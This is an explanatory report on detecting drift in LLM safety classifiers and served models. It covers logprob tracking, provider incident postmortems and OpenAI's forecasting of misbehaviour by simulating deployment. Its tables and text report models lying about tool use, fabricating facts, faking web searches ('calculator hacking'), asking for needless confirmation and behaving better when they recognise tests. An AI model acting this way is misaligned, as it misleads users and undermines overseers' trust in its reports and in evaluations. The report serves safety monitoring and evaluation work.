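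After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt using conformal prediction. The classifier gives a set of labels chosen to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases, and abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. This rate is guaranteed only if new texts resemble the labelled texts used for calibration, so the system reweights the calibration texts to match the new ones. This is importance weighting again, and it failed as before for three of the four classifiers, because calibration and new texts were so easy to tell apart that every calibration text got the minimum weight, which is the same as not reweighting. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share of sets containing the right label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, but Leong tested this on only one kind of shift.

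A second classifier can expose the first one's errors when the two disagree. Leong used an automated attack to produce 49 inputs that one classifier wrongly scored as safe, and Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. This only helps if the second classifier doesn't make the same errors as the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a type of request and were still wrong.

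Leong also measured a fault like the one in Ayyagari's pilot, where a judge used up its output allowance before reaching a verdict. In Leong's case, the program treated the empty answer as a default score. With an allowance of 16 tokens, three reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless inputs, and 117 on harmful inputs with attack text attached. A working judge could therefore start returning default scores if what customers type changes.

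Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to estimate directly how often a classifier's verdicts are wrong. A team can use their method only on a classifier it runs itself, because the method reads the classifier's internal numbers. The method uses labelled examples of the team's own policy to train two probes, small formulas that estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong. One probe checks "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a miss, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a false alarm. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

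The estimates can also show drift. The shop's March filter passed 158 replies, 6 of them wrongly, so a well-calibrated probe would give those verdicts an average error probability of about 4%. A rise to 10% in October would suggest that the filter was wrongly passing a larger share of replies, even if nobody had labelled the October replies. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor tracks counts based on such estimates and raises an alarm when the counts stay high.

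In their drift test, Llama Guard 3 first handled 2,000 ordinary items. The researchers then gradually mixed in a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran the test ten times for each of ten categories, and all 100 runs raised an alarm. At the median alarm, the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. On that schedule, about 400 of its items would already have gone through the filter.

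Sandoval and Topcu then tried to repair the probes with a limited number of new labels. In 79 of 100 cases, this restored performance to within a set tolerance of its earlier level. Even without drift, the reversals caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, across three classifiers and two datasets. The change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points.

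The monitor needs no labels while it runs, but it depends on probes trained on old labels. If a new kind of reply misleads both the classifier and the probe, the estimated error rate can stay low while the real one rises. The verdicts treated as correct came from another model, GPT-5-Nano, which mostly agreed with human labels but could itself change. The drift consisted of categories from benchmarks of the SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix generation, and no attacker was adapting to the monitor.

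*CorrectGuard* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers whose internals the customer can't see. Its models learn from a classifier's past errors and then predict its errors on a new dataset. They transfer to some extent, but they are less useful for more accurate classifiers, because there are fewer errors to learn from and trusting every verdict is hard to improve on.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the size of the change. Eiras and colleagues, for example, turned every reply into a story. If a real update did that to only a tenth of the unsafe replies, the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier would rise from 12% to 14.4%, which the shop would struggle to detect in a file of 40. The experiments show that a classifier can do well on its test set and fail badly on other data. Finding out how often an update changes enough replies for that to matter would require studying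 the models that suppliers actually serve.

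## Observations of how often served models change

The shop's engineers recorded their filter's verdicts in March. Those verdicts may no longer describe the filter in October if its supplier has since changed the model without announcing it, released a new version or retired it.

In a silent change, the model keeps its name and customers get no notice. The supplier might have altered the weights, compressed the model to save money, added hidden instructions or moved it to different hardware. A replay test still passes because the customer's requests haven't changed.

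An announced version usually has a new name. Under strict matching, the replay test stops with an error once an engineer puts the new name in the request. But if the supplier makes an old, undated name point to the new version, the test raises no error. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

After a provider retires a model, live requests to it fail or go to another model, while a replay test keeps passing with the retired model's recorded verdicts.

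Teams can read about new model versions and retirements in a supplier's announcements. To find unannounced changes, someone has to send the same requests repeatedly and compare the answers.

### Checking a model with a one-letter prompt

Running a benchmark every day would reveal many changes, but the cost adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's much cheaper method is to send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.

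They don't look at which token comes back. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones, known as log probabilities or logprobs. Like verdicts, these numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. The method therefore compares averages. For each token $i$, let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ be its average log probability in the first period and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ its average in the second. With $n$ tokens, the test statistic is

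$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in one week and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 in the next. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so $S$ is 0.2. To check whether 0.2 is unusual, a permutation test pools the responses from both weeks, then repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates $S$. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

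To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They trained some copies a little further, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with two alternatives, one that compares longer replies and one that tracks accuracy on algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Method | What it sends | ROC-AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
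|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | One prompt, one-token replies | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Comparison of replies | 25 prompts, 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions, five-token replies | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap widely, so the difference in their overall accuracy is uncertain. The new log probability method is clearly better at finding small changes to the weights. It could reliably detect when about a thousandth of a model's weights were missing, whereas the algebra questions were reliable only when about a sixteenth were missing, and the comparison of replies only when half were.

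### 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, so the same open model at two providers counts twice. Not every endpoint was available the whole time, and the average tracking time works out at about 2.7 months.

The researchers could not confirm when a model had really changed, so they used a stricter rule than in the laboratory. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The method can detect one step of extra training, but this rule would miss many changes of that size.

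They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total tracking time, in years | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
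| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

If changes arrive independently at a constant rate of 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-0.86t}$$

The formula predicts that 39% of endpoints would change at least once between March and October, and 58% over a full year. It fits the data fairly well. For a period of 2.7 months it predicts 18%, and 29 of the 189 endpoints (15%) changed in that time.

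The shop would ideally use the rate for its own supplier, but most of those rates rest on only a few events. Of the low rates, OpenAI's zero is the most informative. By the same reasoning as for zero misses in 200 replies, zero changes in 6.9 years of tracking gives an upper limit of about 0.43 changes a year. That limit is too low if OpenAI tends to change several endpoints together, because the 19 endpoints would then amount to fewer independent observations.

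Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The weights of these models stay fixed, but the provider decides how to compress and run them. Most of the endpoints served open models, so open models were likely to account for a large share of the changes. If all the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints served closed models, the rates would be about 1.1 changes a year for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. This comparison is rough because it includes only three changes to closed models.

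The total of 37 is also somewhat uncertain. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so at most 35 were separate events. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts text to tokens. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

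The survey covers only providers that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten providers in the table. A provider can also make the check harder, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

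The bigger problem for a safety team is that a change in the model doesn't establish a change in safety behaviour. A response to "x" doesn't show whether a filter still recognises a request for bomb-making instructions. A supplier could move the model to new hardware and trigger the alarm while every verdict stayed the same. A suspected change is therefore a reason to rerun the filter on saved replies and count how many verdicts differ. Announced version changes moved some judges' verdicts a lot and others only slightly. The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey's rule ignores small changes, which could still affect verdicts on borderline replies.

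### Finding a change from the reply alone

Two months after the first paper, the same group published a method that works without log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text that the model returns. The method looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the reply.

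These prompts are useful because of how temperature works. If only tokens A and B have a realistic chance, and A's raw score is higher than B's by $\Delta$, then at temperature $T$

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose A and B have equal scores, so the model picks A half the time, and an update then raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and B almost never appears in the replies. If A had started a full point ahead, the model would have picked it every time at the low temperature, before and after the update.

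Exact ties between tokens should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and variation between runs make them common enough to find. The researchers send short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep any prompt that gets more than one answer. When two tokens are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. The researchers then record 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and later send each prompt three more times to check whether the mix of replies has changed. They measure the difference as a total-variation distance, which is infeasible to estimate for whole replies but practical when only two or three different first words occur.

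This method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. Comparing longer replies reached 0.88 but cost $67. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method fails when the provider hides a reasoning model's first words, as Amazon Bedrock does for two of OpenAI's open-weight models.

In an earlier trial, they had checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and seen lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the first survey. The difference doesn't show that providers had become less stable, because the trial covered different endpoints with a different detection rule, and eight is a small number. The provider Together AI publicly confirmed one of the changes, announcing in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral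 model to another Mistral model. The first survey had no such confirmation.

### Incidents in the providers' own accounts

Providers sometimes explain afterwards what went wrong. A replay test would have passed throughout all the incidents below.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

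Even a live test could have missed the early stage. If the shop had used Sonnet 4 as its filter and rerun its 200 saved replies in mid-August, about two of the requests would have gone to the wrong server, compared with about 32 at the peak. The actual counts could have differed from these averages, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too.

If engineers had saved the filter's verdicts on 31 August, during the incident, some would have come from the misconfigured servers. Anthropic began to correct the routing on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September, but replay tests would have kept returning those verdicts for as long as the file was in use. Pinning the version wouldn't have prevented this, because the fault was in how requests were assigned to servers.

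The second bug started on 25 August and occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third was a compiler error that sometimes excluded the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. Both bugs could have corrupted the single word that a filter returns. A replay test would have given the parser only the clean recorded answers, not the corrupted ones.

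Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared.

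In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained another decline in quality, in the coding tool Claude Code and two related products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter replies. It had undone all three by 20 April. Earlier tests had missed the effect of the instruction about length, but one broader evaluation showed that it caused a 3% drop.

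The API was unaffected, so a team that used Claude Code but ran its live tests through the API would have seen no change in those tests. To catch faults like these, a live test has to use the same product and default settings as the real application.

xAI's three incidents also involved instructions that users couldn't see. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Instructions that a provider adds on its own servers aren't in the customer's request, so even strict matching can't detect them. Live tests through xAI's API might have missed these particular incidents too, since the modified prompts were on X.

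OpenAI has given less detail about a fault in August 2026. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reproduces its status notice, which warns that the model could return incomplete or malformed replies, or unexpected content. The incident lasted about ten hours on 14 August. Half a verdict from a judge during those hours would have tested whether the application's parser treats unreadable answers as safe. The shop could save such an answer and replay it, which is one of the better uses of a recording. A recording made on an ordinary day probably wouldn't contain one.

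### Complaints and the 2023 ChatGPT study

Users often believe that a model has got worse when nobody can find a change. The team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex investigated such complaints in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo et al., 2025) reports several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

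A year later, a post asking whether Claude Opus 5.5 had become "dumber" got more than 900,000 views in about a day. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* compares the complaint with results from LiveNerf, a public tracker that tests the model on the same 78 hard questions every day. LiveNerf had found no change up to 23 October 2026, the day before the post appeared, so its results didn't yet cover the day of the post.

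Small tests can also give false alarms. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a database function written by Sonnet 4 that passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that replies to the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness would explain a single failure just as well.

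Much of this concern goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), which found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chishti and colleagues cite this as drift "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were explicitly different, so the study is evidence about an announced update. The measure was also strict, because correct code failed if the model put an explanation or formatting marks around it. The result shows that an update can break an application that expects bare code, but not that the model became worse at programming.

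### When the old model is gone

A model's retirement is harder to notice when the provider redirects requests to another model than when requests fail. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. An application that still requested the old model would have kept working. Chauvin and colleagues saw the replies change and found the explanation in the provider's changelog. They suspect something similar happened to a DeepSeek model at two other providers.

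Retirement also permanently rules out some comparisons. Suppose the shop's supplier withdraws the March filter in September, and in October its replacement gives different verdicts on 12 of the 200 saved replies. To judge whether 12 is a lot, the engineers need to know how often the March filter disagreed with itself, which they can't find out unless somebody ran it twice while it was available. They also can't run it on October's replies to separate a change in the filter from a change in the chatbot. If they add a new test case to the March recording, its verdict will have to come from another model.

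Teams that run an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights and the software. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider's notice, which sometimes never comes. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export directive from the US Commerce Department. The model had been available for three days. Amazon also withdrew it from Bedrock, and it took 19 days to return to GitHub's Copilot. During that time, a customer who had used Fable 5 as a judge had only the verdicts saved in those three days.

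## A field study that replays old conversations with a new model

A one-letter prompt can reveal that a supplier has changed a model, but not whether the new model writes more unsafe replies. OpenAI can measure this for its own models because it has both the unreleased model and people's conversations with the previous one. In June 2026 the company published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release by replaying old conversations with it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and checks its forecasts against real traffic.

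The study uses regeneration with live judging. It measures how often the target model misbehaves, so it provides evidence about target drift but doesn't give any classifier's miss rate. One of its baselines assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did. A team makes much the same assumption when it keeps trusting old verdicts after its chatbot changes.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

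The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a judge prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, run the judge on the new replies, and take the share it flags as the forecast.
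5. After release, run the same judge prompts on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

In the shop's case, a prefix might end with a customer giving the March chatbot an order number, and the October chatbot would write the next reply.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and labelled only the last reply in each conversation. For GPT-5.4, it checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were mainly disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

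### Three hypotheses and two corrections

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, the researchers registered three hypotheses and the tests they would use:

- Simulation forecasts better than the previous model's rates carried forward.
- Simulation forecasts better than Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real conversations on which OpenAI already tests new models. The researchers used the three earlier models to convert scores on this set into real-world rates.
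- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

They scored each forecast by how unsurprising it made the real result. If the judge flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

A lower loss is better, and forecasting exactly $K/N$ gives the lowest possible loss. Common behaviours influence the average more, because being wrong by a factor of two adds about a hundred times as much to the loss at a rate of 300 per 100,000 as at a rate of 3 per 100,000.

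Williams and colleagues preregistered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. After the release they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. These final forecasts came after the release, but the team couldn't have fitted them to the outcome.

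The revision didn't improve every forecast. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the 63.4 that the judge later measured. OpenAI had expected the real rates to be lower than its estimates, because other safeguards also act on ChatGPT's replies.

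After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines. One was in converting the Challenging Prompts scores. The other was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the baselines stronger, and the researchers report the corrected results even though they are less favorable to their method.

### Carrying the old rate forward

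The table gives eight of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
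| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the risk of relying on old results. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. In the last three rows, the old model's rate predicted the new model's rate better than the simulation did.

Simulation beat the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To test the first hypothesis, the researchers took the 20 differences in loss and flipped their signs in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average was at least as favourable to simulation as the observed average (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the hypothesis. Before the corrections, p was 0.20.

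The average error depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Fabricated facts alone account for more than the whole gap between the two methods, so without that category the simulation would have had the lower average error. If every category in the published rates is given the same weight, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 with either method. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21 with the simulation and 5 with the old rates.

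Simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain this by a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when little else has changed. But sorting the categories this way also favours simulation in the first group. The old rate's error equals the amount by which the rate changed, so in that group the old rate was always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and a fairly ordinary forecast would beat it in most categories. A team also can't identify these categories before the release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

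Even so, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reasonably argues that these categories deserve more attention because large changes matter most to a decision about release. Unlike a forecast of "no change", simulation can warn people of such changes. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

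Extremism accounts for three of those 13 cases, and the evidence for it is thin. Challenging Prompts produced no extremist replies from any model, which the researchers count as three wrong answers. Simulation got all three right, but with forecasts such as 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, which fits the published figures, each of the three answers came from a difference of one flagged reply. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 cases right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Simulation also predicted the rates themselves more accurately than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected the baseline after seeing the results.

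The old rates in this study are also much better than what most teams have on file. They come from about 200,000 real conversations, labelled by the same judge as the new ones, whereas a replay suite has a few hundred verdicts saved from whatever judge was running at the time. OpenAI couldn't reuse its own old verdicts, because its graders had changed since it published GPT-5's Challenging Prompts results in August 2025. It recomputed those results before comparing them with later models'.

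### The environment and the ageing prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't match the system that serves customers. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2, which is the forecast, and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate on prefixes from its own traffic. Then

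$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}}=\frac{\text{real rate}}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}$$

The first factor is the environment error. The model and the conversations are the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from how the model is run. The second factor is the prefix error, where the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast looks perfect despite both errors.

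The environment was the main cause of most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is the best evidence so far on the theoretical worry that a new model given old prefixes continues conversations that the old model steered. The effect was modest for these two models, whose conversations were one to four months apart, but a factor of 2.5 is still the difference between 40 unsafe replies and 100.

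The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. If old prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main problem was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. As in Anthropic's incidents with Claude Code, the test ran differently from the real application, and here that difference caused more error than several months of change in what people typed.

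In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI edits its standing instructions while a model is in service, so the weekly changes don't come only from users. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

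### New failures in old conversations

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later had GPT-5.1 write new replies to GPT-5's conversations, their automatic search found the behaviour, so it would have found it before the release. GPT-5's saved replies could not have revealed it, because GPT-5 hadn't behaved that way. An old prompt can therefore expose a new fault if the new model writes the reply.

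The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic, as the third hypothesis predicted. The limit of 0.003% comes from the sample size. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain about 20 examples, and the researchers assume that their search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. They cite only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, as "limited positive evidence" for this assumption.

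Another advantage of old conversations is that they look less like tests than invented prompts do. Models can often recognise a test and may behave better during one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Their format often made it obvious that they were tests, with exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

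GPT-5.2 also mentioned being tested for alignment less often in simulation (0.007% of replies) than in real use (0.018%). A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests the difference arises because failing tools prompt such remarks.

### When the next reply depends on tools

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it may open files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The files have usually changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

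OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model make up the tools' answers. The researchers took about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. They used these to simulate GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.4 playing the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical request could get an identical answer, including any error that occurred at the time
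- a copy of the code as it was that day, in which the simulator could actually run commands
- a searchable collection of tool requests and answers from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

To test the realism, they showed another GPT-5.4 model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

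That is a big improvement, but GPT-5.4 both produced the fakes and tried to detect them, so it may overlook its own mistakes. Rates of misbehaviour are a more direct test. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. The original conversation also becomes less useful if the new model takes very different steps, and a safety team would most want to study a model that does so.

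### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Most outsiders can't access ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share. They took 100,000 conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply for every conversation.

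The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations, so using prefixes about two years old increased the average error by roughly 40%. In comparisons of two models, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which one misbehaved less in real use. That is better than chance but not accurate enough for choosing a model.

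Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, look at where WildChat fails. They added two older models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in old WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its real one. But in six categories linked to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the same post's mean error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, though the two figures were presumably averaged differently. Larger errors in the tool-use categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

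An outside auditor usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the judge in the main study didn't have that reasoning, its mean error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But it became much worse at spotting replies that conceal uncertainty.

Old prompts lost much less of their value than a team reusing them might have feared, provided that the current model wrote the answers and one judge labelled everything. The study doesn't show that the same is true of old answers or old verdicts, and its results may not apply to agents.

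### One judge for the forecast and the result

The same judge produced the forecasts and the real rates, so its mistakes can cancel out in the comparison. If it misses half of all hateful replies and the true rate is 80 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real traffic, it flags 40 per 100,000 in each and the forecast looks perfect. Using a fixed judge keeps judge drift out of the comparison, but agreement shows only that the judge flags simulated and real replies at similar rates. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but the new study contains no new human labels.

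The traffic also excludes business customers, programmers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. People planning something harmful may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, in which case the rates measured in real traffic would be too low as well.

Each simulation replaces only one reply. Williams and colleagues write that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but they give no figures. That result may not hold for longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long-running work had failed during internal use in new ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured.

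The simulation also can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends deliberate attacks and targeted tests for anything rarer. With perhaps a few thousand conversations a month, the shop could run the simulation cheaply but would see too few unsafe replies to forecast a rate.

All the authors work at OpenAI, and they studied OpenAI's models with OpenAI's judge on data that nobody else can see. The company has kept using the method, and replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.5 before releasing the newer model. Press coverage has made the results sound stronger than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and the 54% without mentioning that they rest on 13 cases, and leaves out the comparison with the previous model's rates. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have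 repeated the forecasts on another provider's traffic. An outsider could redo the WildChat half of the study, but would still need a provider's real rates to check the forecasts.

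## Estimating error from recorded verdicts and a small live sample

OpenAI could compare its forecasts with real traffic without knowing how many unsafe replies its judge missed. But a team that wants to know how many unsafe replies its chatbot writes has to measure the judge's mistakes, using replies that people have labelled. A few hundred labels may be enough if the team combines them with the judge's verdicts on all the other replies. The conclusions it can draw depend on whether the labelled replies come from March or October, even when the calculation is the same.

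### Correcting a flagged rate for known errors

The share of replies that a judge flags differs from the share that are unsafe, because the judge misses some unsafe replies and flags some safe ones. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe replies. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Its specificity $c$ is the share of safe replies that it passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged share is then

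$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-c)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

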